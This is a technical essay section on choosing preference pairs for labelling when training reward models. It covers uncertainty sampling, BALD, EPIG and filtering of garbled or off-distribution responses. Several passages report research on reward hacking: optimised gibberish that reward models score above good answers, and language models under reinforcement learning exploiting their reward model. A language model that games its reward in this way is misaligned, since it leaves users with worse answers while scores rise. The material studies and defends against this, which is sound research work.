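None of the three papers includes among its main results a dataset map of the actively chosen pairs, which is the analysis that exposed the problem in visual question answering. On a map of preference pairs, the region to check would be the left edge at mid-height, where the model's probability for the label stays near 0.5 throughout training. If BALD or uncertainty sampling chose many pairs from that region, collecting several new labels for each would show which pairs people also find hard to judge and which are hard only for the model.

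## Garbled, off-distribution and adversarial responses

Some preference pairs contain a response that no user would want, such as a string of random characters, an answer to a different question, or text optimised to score highly with a reward model. Reward models are trained on few such responses, so these pairs might use up a labelling budget, as questions about lettering did in visual question answering, but only if the selection rule picks them and the model learns nothing general from their labels. If experts provide the labels, it also matters whether judging the pair required an expert.

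The answers differ between types of pair. Only one type, two garbled responses side by side, closely resembles the lettering questions.

| Item | Does uncertainty select it? | Does disagreement select it? | Can the model learn the label? | Does the label need an expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about lettering (2021 models) | Yes | Often | No | No |
| Good response and random text | No | No | It already has | No |
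| Two garbled responses | Yes | At first | Only that neither is better | No |
| Ordinary response and readable off-distribution response | Sometimes | Often, unless the models share an error | Usually | Depends on the subject |
| Ordinary response and adversarial response | No | Yes, unless the models share an error | Yes | Rarely |

### Random text beside a good answer

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured how Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2, scores random text. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers scored eight sequences of 2,048 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The random sequences averaged −3.42, while GPT-5's answers averaged +17.48.

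The gap is 20.9 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers the random text is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{20.9}} \approx 8 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about one in 1.2 billion. Nobody should take that number literally, but uncertainty sampling uses only the ranking. The pair has an entropy of about 0.00000003 bits, compared with 1 bit for an exact tie, so it would be among the last that uncertainty sampling picked. Its label would also teach the model almost nothing, because the model already predicts it.

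Selecting by disagreement would not pick the pair either. A second reward model, based on Qwen3-8B, gave random text an average score of −7.94 and the GPT-5 answers +8.12. If these two models formed an ensemble, the entropy of their average prediction would be about a millionth of a bit, and BALD cannot exceed that. However, the Qwen model scored 1 per cent of the random sequences above the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. These eight sequences, out of 800, could all belong to one prompt with a badly scored answer.

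This holds only if disagreement is measured on the gap between two responses' scores. The two models' raw scores for random text differ by 4.5 points, but that doesn't show that they disagree about its quality. Two reward models can give very different raw scores and still agree on every comparison, because only the gaps matter, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. A rule that selects responses by the spread of their raw scores could therefore pick random text even when the models agree on how it compares with other responses.

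### Two garbled responses

When both responses are random, however, uncertainty sampling would put most pairs near the top of its list. Among the eight random sequences for each prompt, the lowest score averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33. If the scores are normally distributed, eight draws span about 2.85 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation is about 0.64 and two random sequences typically differ by about 0.7 points. At that difference, the reward model gives the higher-scoring sequence a 67 per cent chance of winning, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. Even the highest and lowest of the eight, 1.83 points apart, have an entropy of 0.58 bits, about twice that of an ordinary pair whose scores differ by three points.

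A person forced to choose between two garbled responses would pick at random. If the reward model learns this from the labels, its predictions for other garbled pairs move from 67 per cent towards 50, and their entropy rises from 0.92 bits towards 1. Labelling some of these pairs therefore makes uncertainty sampling slightly more likely to pick the rest. These labels are also useless in practice, because nobody needs to know which of two random strings is better.

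BALD might also pick a few garbled pairs at first. If one reward model scores the first string 0.7 points higher and another scores the second 0.7 points higher, the pair's BALD score is about 0.08 bits. This ranks it slightly above an ordinary pair on which two models predict 70 and 40 per cent, which scores 0.07. Once the models have learned that the odds are even for the garbled pair, their predictions match and the score falls to zero, as it does for a coin toss.

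### How common are broken responses?

Whether garbled pairs matter depends on how many the pool contains, and there is little evidence on this. Votes on Chatbot Arena give a loose upper limit. Visitors to this website compare answers from two anonymous language models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that did not change during that time. Voters rejected both answers in 17.1 per cent of cases.

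Most of those answers were probably readable but wrong or unhelpful. The rate also depends on the voters. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even among votes by the same person. These extra votes replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ties stayed the same. A pair of responses that would have produced a usable preference in 2023 might have produced none a year later, even though neither response had got worse.

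Counting empty responses gives a narrower measure. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports that 101 of the 61,135 pairs in a version of UltraFeedback, or 0.17 per cent, contained at least one empty response. The preferred response was empty in 37 pairs and the rejected one in 75, including 11 pairs where both were empty. In the remaining 26 of those 37 pairs, an empty response was marked as preferred over one with text.

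There are 11 pairs with two empty responses, whereas one would expect $37 \times 75 / 61{,}135 \approx 0.05$ if empty responses occurred independently. Some prompts evidently cause both responses to fail, so a low rate of broken responses does not guarantee that pairs of them are extremely rare. Still, these 11 pairs can use up at most 11 labels. The count excludes garbled text that isn't empty, which is harder to detect automatically.

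The rate can be much higher in data from small models. *TOUMAII* (2026) describes a dataset of machine-generated pairs for training models to call software tools. Only 46.8 per cent of its 9.6 million candidate pairs remained after cleaning, though some of those removed were duplicates. Up to 75 per cent of the smallest model's rejected responses contained no tool call that a parser could read. The larger models more often called the right tool with the wrong inputs, an error that made up as much as 50 per cent of their failures.

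Software can find most of these failures without a labeller. A parser detects a missing tool call, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a simple check that removes any pair with a missing response before training.

Active selection has also failed on preference data with no sign that broken responses were the cause. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no benefit from uncertainty sampling or ensemble disagreement on machine-written summaries. Active selection also failed in a test by Oh and colleagues, who describe the pools they used as rich and on-distribution.

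### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar responses

Readable off-distribution responses are harder to classify. A reward model trained on short factual answers may have to score a long poem, and its prediction could be confident or uncertain, and right or wrong. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that unfamiliar responses lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. The predicted probabilities were least reliable for responses moderately unlike the training data, and more reliable for very unusual responses than for ordinary ones. The result for very unusual responses is consistent with the scores for random text, which a reward model can rightly reject.

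Disagreement between reward models can be a sign that a response is unfamiliar. For each of several tasks and model sizes, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained language models five times. The pretrained models differed only in their random seed. On data like the training data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds were each used to choose the best of 16 responses, the choices differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the reward models increased the disagreement, because it produced responses less like the training data.

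Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model, which takes much less compute, produced less disagreement. Gleave and Irving had suspected that this was the reason for their own negative result. To test their ensemble, they trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. The ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with its error.

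Several reward models can also make the same mistake. In the preference data for one task, about 8 per cent of responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the average of five reward models, about half were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a response is far from the training data, so disagreement may be low where a label would be most useful.

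No clever formula can get round this using the scores alone, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. In a simple version of their argument, reward model $j$ gives a response the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the response's quality, $c$ is an error that all the models share, and $u_j$ is an error of model $j$ alone. Suppose every model gives the response 8. Its quality might be 8, with no error, or 2, with a shared error of 6. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is the disagreement, which depends only on the $u_j$. Some outside evidence of quality, such as a human label, is needed to tell the cases apart. A random draw from the pool at least has a chance of providing it.

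High disagreement between reward models does not always mean that a response is far from their training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared language models trained with different values of $\beta$, the constant in direct preference optimisation. As $\beta$ increased, the language models' responses moved closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed about them more.

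More direct measures of unfamiliarity exist. Xu and colleagues trained a single reward model that takes two responses together and also computes

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi},$$

where $\phi$ describes the pair in numbers, $\lambda$ is a constant, and $\Sigma$ is large in directions that the training pairs covered poorly. An unfamiliar pair gets a high $u$, whereas a familiar near-tie does not. On two benchmarks unlike the training data, $u$ was higher on average than on the training data, and the reward model made more mistakes on pairs with a high $u$. Sending these pairs to a stronger judge, a language model that reasons before it answers, improved accuracy more than sending the same number at random.

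That is good evidence for asking a better judge about unfamiliar pairs, but weaker evidence for training on the answers. The judge's verdict is useful for that pair even if the reward model learns nothing from it. By the same standard, questions about lettering would have been excellent ones to send to a person, who could have read the text and answered them.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) also needed only one reward model. A small network was trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and its errors were then used as a sign that a response was unusual. In the test, a language model wrote up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem and the reward model chose one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent with fewer candidates but was only 71.5 per cent with 512, because a larger set contains more bad answers that happen to score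 well. Subtracting a penalty for unusual responses raised these figures to 82.6 and 81.1 per cent. The unusual answers that scored highest were therefore often wrong, and the network could identify many of them without relying on disagreement between reward models.

### Mismatched responses as free training data

Responses written for other prompts are off-distribution but cost nothing to label. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, paired such responses with the original ones. A response written for the prompt automatically beats one written for a different prompt, and two responses to other prompts count as a tie. From each original pair they could make 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six ties.

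Most of the new pairs were too easy. The researchers ran an existing reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so they kept about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million new pairs they checked, or 35 per cent. Because they already knew the labels, they could filter by the model's actual error instead of its uncertainty.

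Training on the larger dataset raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Accuracy rose most on difficult conversations, from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6 to 90.6. Leaving out the ties made little difference to language models trained with the reward model. One measure of their quality fell slightly and another rose, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the pairs with a clear winner. Unlike the lettering questions, off-topic responses can therefore teach a reward model something general, in this case to rely more on the prompt and less on features such as length.

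### Adversarial responses

Zhang and colleagues also found that leading reward models can score optimised gibberish above good answers. The reward model is then confidently wrong. A ten-point gap gives an entropy of about 0.0007 bits whichever response scores higher, so uncertainty sampling skips the pair either way. But the label would add almost nothing to the training loss if the good response scored higher, and about 10 if the bad one did, which would strongly correct the model.

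A second reward model may not make the same mistake. If it scores the better response ten points higher, the two models' average prediction is 50 per cent and BALD is 0.999 bits, almost the maximum for a pair. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of disagreement to identify adversarial responses and then trained reward models to reject them.

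They first checked whether disagreement indicates low quality, using a third, larger reward model as the standard. The correlation between disagreement and quality was practically zero (−0.05) on ordinary responses but −0.70 on adversarial ones, where disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in quality. The second figure may overstate the relationship, because the search favoured responses on which the two models disagreed, and a wider range of disagreement tends to strengthen a correlation. The paper also uses one symbol for both plain disagreement and a weighted difference in which a low score from the second model counts heavily. If the figure is based on the weighted version, part of the correlation reflects the second model's ability to recognise bad responses.

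The researchers paired each adversarial response with an above-average ordinary one and labelled the ordinary one as better, without asking a human to compare them. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human-labelled data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they searched for responses that fooled the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

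With the resulting reward models, reinforcement learning kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model before reward hacking began, when scores rose while quality fell. The method was also more stable than training on Liu and colleagues' mismatched responses, although Bukharin and colleagues considered that a strong alternative. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0 per cent compared with 83.3, so the benefit was mainly in robustness. The process took about three times as much computing as the standard one.

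These pairs were learnable. A few thousand labels were enough to stop the search from finding new failures, whereas the models in visual question answering gained little from about 100,000 hard questions. The first thousand pairs helped, but adding many more made the final language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses were too similar to one another and that the reward model overfitted to them.

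The training may not protect against every kind of adversarial response. The search is only known to have failed in the form the researchers used, and it cannot find responses that fool both reward models. Zhang and colleagues proposed adversarial training as a defence against the gibberish they found, but did not test it.

### An expert's queue

The strongest argument for the analogy is that garbled responses can waste experts' time. Suppose a project can pay experts to label 200 pairs of mathematical proofs, and the pool contains 300 pairs in which one response is obvious nonsense that one reward model rates highly. If the models confidently disagree on those pairs, each pair scores close to 1 bit, while a pair of proofs on which they predict 70 and 40 per cent scores 0.07 bits. A rule that picked the 200 pairs with the most disagreement all at once would send the experts only pairs containing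 nonsense.

Smaller batches would help if the reward models learned quickly. With batches of 20, the experts might label 20 bad pairs, after which the models would agree on the other bad pairs and the remaining 180 labels could go to proofs. But Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs in each round, five times this project's whole budget. Learnable items can still use up a small budget before the model has learned from them.

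The cost of sending gibberish to experts depends on how the project pays them. An expert paid by the hour can reject it in seconds, so the project wastes little money. If the project pays by the pair, or budgets by labels instead of hours, gibberish uses as much of the budget as a proof.

In either case, somebody else could usually have supplied the label. Bukharin and colleagues asked four people to compare adversarial and ordinary responses without telling them which method had produced each one. For three large reward models, the human judges disagreed with the reward model and preferred the ordinary response in 79 to 100 per cent of the sampled pairs. Automatic judges were less dependable. On the responses that fooled one of the reward models, the human judges disagreed with it 83 per cent of the time, but Llama 405B, a large language model, did so only 24 per cent of the time. A language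 model used to screen the queue may therefore miss some failures that a layperson would catch.

Screening can also discard readable responses that are worth labeling. An unusual proof might be nonsense or a correct argument by an unfamiliar method, and a layperson cannot tell which. A pair containing such a proof may be as far from the reward models' training data as a garbled pair, but it is worth half an hour of an expert's time.

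## Selection rules meant to avoid unlearnable items

A model's ability to learn an item is easiest to judge once the item has a label, and dataset maps and related measures all require one. A selection rule works on unlabelled items, so it has to predict learnability from something else, such as the model's predictions, its record on items already labelled, or substitutes for the missing labels.

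### Expected predictive information gain

BALD measures how much a label would reveal about a model's parameters. In 2023 Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed replacing it with the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures how much the label would reveal about the answers people will want from the model. The user describes those future questions with a target input distribution $p_*(x_*)$, which in practice is a sample of unlabelled inputs like the ones the model will face. If $y$ is the label on offer for item $x$, and $y_*$ is the unknown answer for a target input $x_*$, then

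$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)\,p(y \mid x)}\bigl[H[p(y_* \mid x_*)] - H[p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]\bigr].$$

This is the average drop in the entropy of a target prediction after the model learns $y$. It equals the mutual information between $y$ and $y_*$, averaged over target inputs, so nobody has to retrain the model to compute it. With $K$ plausible versions of the model, one estimates the joint probability of two answers as

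$$\hat p(y, y_* \mid x, x_*) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(y \mid x)\,p_i(y_* \mid x_*)$$

and checks how far it departs from the product of the two separate probabilities.

Here is an invented example with four versions of a model and yes-or-no questions. The numbers under each version are its probabilities of "yes".

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) |
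|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| Related | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the related question, the probability that both answers are "yes" is $(0.81 + 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.41$. The probability that both are "no" is the same, so the answers match 82 per cent of the time, which gives 0.32 bits. For the unrelated question, the probability that both answers are "yes" is $(0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01)/4 = 0.25$, the same as if the answers were independent. BALD gives both questions the same score because the versions disagree equally about each.

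Whether EPIG skips questions about lettering depends on how the versions' predictions for different signs are correlated. If each version has memorised different accidental patterns, their disagreements about one sign are unrelated to their disagreements about the next, and EPIG is near zero. But suppose versions 1 and 2 lean towards "stop" on every sign and versions 3 and 4 lean towards "exit". Their predictions for different signs then rise and fall together, as in the related row, and EPIG selects the question for labelling even though the real answers are unrelated. EPIG is calculated from the correlations between a model's predictions, whether or not those correlations are real, just as entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities, whether or not they are accurate.

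### Results on pools with many irrelevant items

EPIG performed well on the pool of 100,000 items where BALD did far worse than random choice. Bickford Smith and colleagues also built three pools of handwritten digits and acquired 300 labels from each. In the messiest pool, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, but all ten digits were equally common, so about 80 per cent of the items were irrelevant. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice on all three pools, and its lead over BALD was largest on the messiest. It still performed well when the researchers drew the target inputs from the pool itself, with no indication of which digits mattered.

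In an earlier version of this work, Kirsch and colleagues tested JEPIG, a related score that considers a whole set of target inputs jointly. JEPIG subtracts from BALD the information that is irrelevant to the target answers, as in the expression that Young later derived. To estimate the subtracted part, they trained another model on the first model's predictions for the target inputs. They mixed pictures of clothing into a pool of digits, and digits into a pool of clothing. JEPIG led to higher accuracy than BALD in every combination they tried and selected fewer junk items in all but one.

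They also say that ignoring the target inputs would do little harm if most of the difficulty lies in learning general features, such as the edges and textures in photographs. A model may learn these as well from an irrelevant picture as from a relevant one.

Random choice may have looked better in past studies than it would on real pools. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) points out that researchers usually test on curated pools, where a random item is rarely a bad one. In its experiments on models that also learn from unlabelled data, BALD sometimes did worse than random choice, while EPIG gave a reliable improvement.

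However, the irrelevant items in the digit experiments were easy to learn, since a network needs only a few examples to recognise a 4. The experiments show that EPIG can avoid learnable items that are irrelevant, but they didn't include relevant items that are unlearnable, like the lettering questions.

### Density weighting and filtering beforehand

Density weighting is an older remedy, described in Settles's survey. It multiplies an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the $N$ items in the pool:

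$$\text{score}(x) = H[p(\cdot \mid x)] \times \Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(x, x_i)\Bigr)^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much similarity counts. With $\beta = 1$, an isolated oddity with an entropy of 3 bits and an average similarity of 0.05 scores 0.15. A question about zebras with 2 bits and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.6, so the weighting works as intended. But a lettering question with 3 bits and plenty of similar questions around it, also averaging 0.3, scores 0.9 and goes to the labeller first.

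One could instead delete the irrelevant items before selection starts. Bickford Smith and colleagues object that this requires knowing each item's relevance at the outset, which is often impractical. Knowing the target distribution is not enough to judge relevance, because an item that is rare under that distribution can still have an informative label if it shares certain features with a target input. A pencil drawing of a zebra, for example, is unlike any photograph but might help a model recognise zebras in photographs. They add that for inputs with many dimensions, such as pictures, probability density is a surprisingly poor guide to which ones are unrepresentative.

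### Updating the representation as labels arrive

EPIG can identify related items only if the model represents them as related. One way to get a good representation without paying for labels is to train an encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, on the unlabelled pool. The encoder is then kept fixed while a small classifier on top of it learns from the labels. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2026), in *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, found that EPIG's accuracy with this setup fell when the encoder was trained on pools with fewer relevant items. An encoder trained without labels captures whatever varies most in the data. In chest X-rays this includes bones, implants and scanning artefacts, which vary more than the fluid beside the lungs that a doctor might want to detect.

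Their more successful remedy was to fine-tune the encoder at regular intervals on the labels gathered so far. They tried it on three pools: handwritten 5s and 6s among pictures of clothing (with a budget of 500 labels), five classes of small photographs among many irrelevant ones (10,000 labels), and chest X-rays (6,000 labels). The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs.

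| Encoder | Selection | Digits | Photographs | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Random | 92.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| Fixed | EPIG | 98.5 | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| Updated | Random | 96.2 | 77.1 | 81.7 |
| Updated | EPIG | 99.6 | 80.9 | 83.2 |

On the X-rays, updating the encoder improved the results of random selection by 7 points, and adding EPIG gained only about 1.5 more. If a model seems unable to learn certain items, a team should therefore check whether a frozen encoder is the cause before adopting a more sophisticated selection rule.

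Even the best method, EPIG with an updated encoder, chose mostly irrelevant items to label. On the photographs, 22 per cent of its choices came from the five relevant classes, compared with 9 per cent for EPIG with the fixed encoder and 6 per cent for random choice. On the digits, another method, SIMILAR, used 486 of its 500 labels on 5s and 6s but reached only 93.8 per cent accuracy, while EPIG with the updated encoder used 206 on them and reached 99.6 per cent. The methods used different models, so the accuracies do not isolate the effect of selection. Even so, a high share of relevant labels is clearly not enough to make a selection rule good.

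### Cartography Active Learning

*Cartography Active Learning* (Zhang and Plank, 2021) turns the dataset map into a selection rule by mapping only the labelled items. Each round has four steps.

1. Train the main model on the labelled items and record each item's correctness over the epochs.
2. Mark the items with a correctness of 0.2 or less as "low" and the rest as "high".
3. Train a small second classifier to predict this mark from the main model's internal features.
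4. Apply the second classifier to the pool and label the 50 items whose probability of being "high" is closest to 0.5.

These items should lie on the border between hard-to-learn and ambiguous, where Zhang and Plank expected the model to learn most. The rule relies on items with similar features being similarly hard. This suits collective outliers, because a classifier trained on fifty failures on lettering questions could probably recognise another such question. The rule would fail if the main model memorised the fifty answers within a few epochs, because their correctness would then exceed 0.2 and they would count as learnable. Measuring correctness on labelled items left out of training would avoid this.

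The researchers tested the rule on AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, and TREC, a set of questions in six. They started with 1,000 labels on AGNews and 500 on TREC, then added 1,500 to each. On AGNews the model reached 81.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 82.0 per cent it reached with all 120,000 labels. On TREC it reached 72.4 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for the full dataset. The TREC comparison is hard to interpret because the model trained on the full dataset may have been trained badly, given that it scored nine points lower than the one trained on 2,000 labels.

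The paper describes the rule as competitive with least confidence and entropy, but its table of significance tests shows the rule ahead of every other method on both datasets. Least confidence and entropy also beat random choice on both, even though least confidence began by selecting hard-to-learn items on AGNews. Any unlearnable items in these pools were therefore too few or too weak in effect to cancel the benefit of active learning, so the experiment does not test the rule where it is most needed.

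The second classifier's ability to recognise hard items also cannot explain the method's early advantage. Zhang and Plank report that their method outperformed the others in the early rounds, but the second classifier was no better than chance until the fifth or sixth round. They also chose the 0.2 threshold by comparing final accuracies. On TREC the other thresholds gave final accuracies between 67.6 and 70.6 per cent, and a team buying its first labels would not know which threshold to use.

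### Reducible holdout loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, worked on a neighbouring problem. They had labels for everything but more data than they could afford to train on, and wanted to skip the items that would not help. Let $D_t$ be the data the model has trained on so far and $D_{\text{ho}}$ a holdout set of other labelled items. The best item to train on is the one that most raises the probability of the holdout labels. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too slow, but Bayes' rule lets one turn the question round:

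$$\log p(y_{\text{ho}} \mid x_{\text{ho}}; D_t, (x,y)) = \log p(y \mid x; D_{\text{ho}}, D_t) - \log p(y \mid x; D_t) + \text{constant}.$$

An item helps to predict the holdout set to the extent that the holdout set helps to predict the item. Writing $L$ for the loss, $-\log p$, and using a second model trained on the holdout set alone as an approximation, one gets the reducible holdout loss:

$$L[y \mid x; D_t] - L[y \mid x; D_{\text{ho}}].$$

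The subtracted term is called the irreducible loss. These invented values show how the subtraction works.

| Item | Current model's loss | Holdout model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |
| Question about lettering | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Unlike the holdout data | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Learnable but not yet learnt | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

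A rule that selected the items with the highest loss would pick mislabelled items first. In an experiment on CIFAR-100 with 10 per cent of the labels corrupted, selection by highest loss ended at 4 per cent accuracy. Training on items in random order reached 50 per cent, and selection by reducible loss reached 60 per cent.

On a set of a million clothing pictures from the web, the method took 2 epochs to match the best accuracy that random order reached in 50, and its final accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 70 for random order. The holdout model was useful even though its own accuracy was only 62 per cent. Selecting items by lowest irreducible loss alone reached only 48 per cent. Avoiding hard items is a poor rule by itself because it favours items that the model has already learnt.

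These savings are in training steps, not labels. *No Train No Gain* (2023) explains that they require training the holdout model, running it over the whole training set and making extra predictions for each batch. In that paper's experiments, which pretrained language models with a fixed amount of computing, the gains disappeared when compared with a well-tuned baseline.

Both terms of the formula contain the label $y$, so active learning cannot use it directly. One solution is to average over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, for both the item and the holdout set. This gives the mutual information between them, which is called JEPIG. The averaging discards the most useful evidence about unlearnable items. Labels drawn from the model follow whatever patterns it already predicts, so they cannot show, as real holdout labels can, that training on thousands of lettering questions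 does not help with the next one.

One could also have a cheap labeller, such as a language model, label a large sample and compute the reducible loss from its answers, though Mindermann and colleagues did not test this. The method should expose the lettering questions if the language model can read. It would be riskier for preference pairs of proofs, because a judge that overlooks errors and rewards neat presentation produces labels that are easy to predict from style. The pairs that most need an expert would then look as if the reward model had already learnt them.

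### Keeping the wasted queries

Querying an item that has no useful answer can still help train the selector to avoid similar items. Some preference datasets lose this information by dropping pairs marked "incomparable". In the experiment with 1s and 7s, Bickford Smith and colleagues labelled all other digits "neither" and kept them in the training data. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth likewise put all irrelevant items into one extra class.

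Kirsch and colleagues tried keeping junk items and training the model to give every ordinary label the same probability on them. This works with a disagreement score, because versions of the model that all predict equal probabilities do not disagree. With entropy, it would make junk items more likely to be selected, because entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal. An explicit "neither" class works with both scores, since a model can become confident that an item belongs to it. Kirsch and colleagues also tried rejecting junk items without adding them to the training data. Rejection takes no human effort in a simulation, but in a real project somebody has to look at the item first.

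A separate abstention classifier, trained to predict which items will get no usable answer, serves the same purpose without changing the main model. In the earlier example, 9,500 zebra questions and 9,500 lettering questions remain after the first batch. If a classifier trained on that batch correctly flags 90 per cent of the lettering questions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the zebra questions, removing the flagged items leaves 950 lettering questions and 9,025 zebra questions. Even if the next batch of 1,000 included all 950 lettering questions, later batches would contain only zebra questions.

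The classifier needs examples of what to flag, and labellers can supply only some of them. A labeller can press "cannot judge" when two responses are both garbled, or when the question is "What is on the shelf?" and the shelf holds several things. Nobody would press it for a question about a clearly printed word on a wall, because a person can answer that easily. Evidence that such questions are useless for training has to come from the model's record, as in Cartography Active Learning. A project therefore needs separate marks for items that people cannot answer and items that the model fails to learn from.

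### Labelling to train and reviewing to decide

So far, we have valued a label for what a model can learn from it about other items. But sometimes people need the answer for the item itself, as when a company must decide whether to send a particular reply to a customer.

| Item | Value of a label for training | Value of a verdict on this item |
|---|---|---|
| Question about lettering | None for a model that cannot read | High if somebody needs the answer |
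| Proof with an error the model cannot detect | Little | High |
| Near-tie between two different responses | Some, about what people prefer | Low, since either response will do |
| Two garbled responses | None after the first few | None, since both should be rejected |

Xu and colleagues tested the second use by sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge. Their reward model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 6,766 pairs, and the judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They ignored how close the two scores were, reasoning that a stronger judge cannot do much about a pair that people disagree on. If the judge declared a tie, the system treated the odds as even.

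| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |

The reward model alone scored 87.3 per cent on RewardBench and 68.0 per cent on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can ignore style. The judge alone scored 92.3 and 88.1 per cent. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5 per cent of pairs to the judge achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement.

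The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls took more time when pairs were selected by uncertainty. Selection by uncertainty still did better than random selection when both took about the same time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6 per cent in 540 seconds, whereas random selection reached 89.1 per cent in 541.

The benefit was smaller when the researchers used the combined system to train a language model. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the model won 29.8 per cent of comparisons when uncertain pairs were sent to the judge, 28.5 per cent when random pairs were sent and 28.1 per cent with no judge. On MT-Bench, the best runs with uncertain and random pairs tied.

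Xu and colleagues suggest training the reward model on the judge's verdicts as a natural next step, but they did not do this. A project that both reviews pairs and trains on the verdicts could record the two purposes separately. If the reward model keeps sending proofs with subtle errors to an expert and never improves on them, the project should stop collecting those labels for training but keep having the proofs reviewed.

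### Rare failures that look like outliers

Every rule that discounts unusual items can discard something important. Suppose one response in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. A holdout set of 5,000 responses will more likely than not contain no such case, so the holdout model cannot learn to predict its label. The item's irreducible loss is then high, and the rule skips it as if it were noise.

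Mindermann and colleagues built this preference into one of their tests. They kept all the pictures from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 but only 6 per cent of those from the other 80, which they called "low relevance". Their method selected somewhat fewer pictures from the rare classes than random choice did. They counted this as a success, which it was if the aim is average accuracy. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that the method might neglect data about minority groups for the same reason, though it might also favour such groups because models learn the majority faster. They suggest investigating whether a holdout set that represents the groups fairly would help.

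EPIG has a similar weakness and a similar remedy. Suppose an item's label would give 0.32 bits of information about dangerous doses and none about anything else. If dangerous doses make up one in 10,000 target inputs, the item's EPIG is 0.000032 bits, lower than that of almost any ordinary item. Raising their share to a tenth of the target inputs increases its EPIG to 0.032 bits. The target distribution should therefore reflect how much each kind of error matters as well as how often the situation arises. This remedy works only for failures that someone has anticipated and can find examples of.

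Filters that use difficulty alone have removed useful data. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, removing the pictures that a model learnt most slowly did more harm than removing random ones. Dropping the hardest half of a preference dataset halved one model's score in school mathematics. An item that one model cannot learn may also be useful for training its successor, so it is safer to set such items aside than to delete them.

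Checking a random sample of the discarded items will catch a filter that is badly wrong, but not one that loses a few important items. If a filter discards 10,000 items and an expert finds nothing important among 100 of them, as many as about 3 per cent of the discarded items, or 300, could still be important at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.
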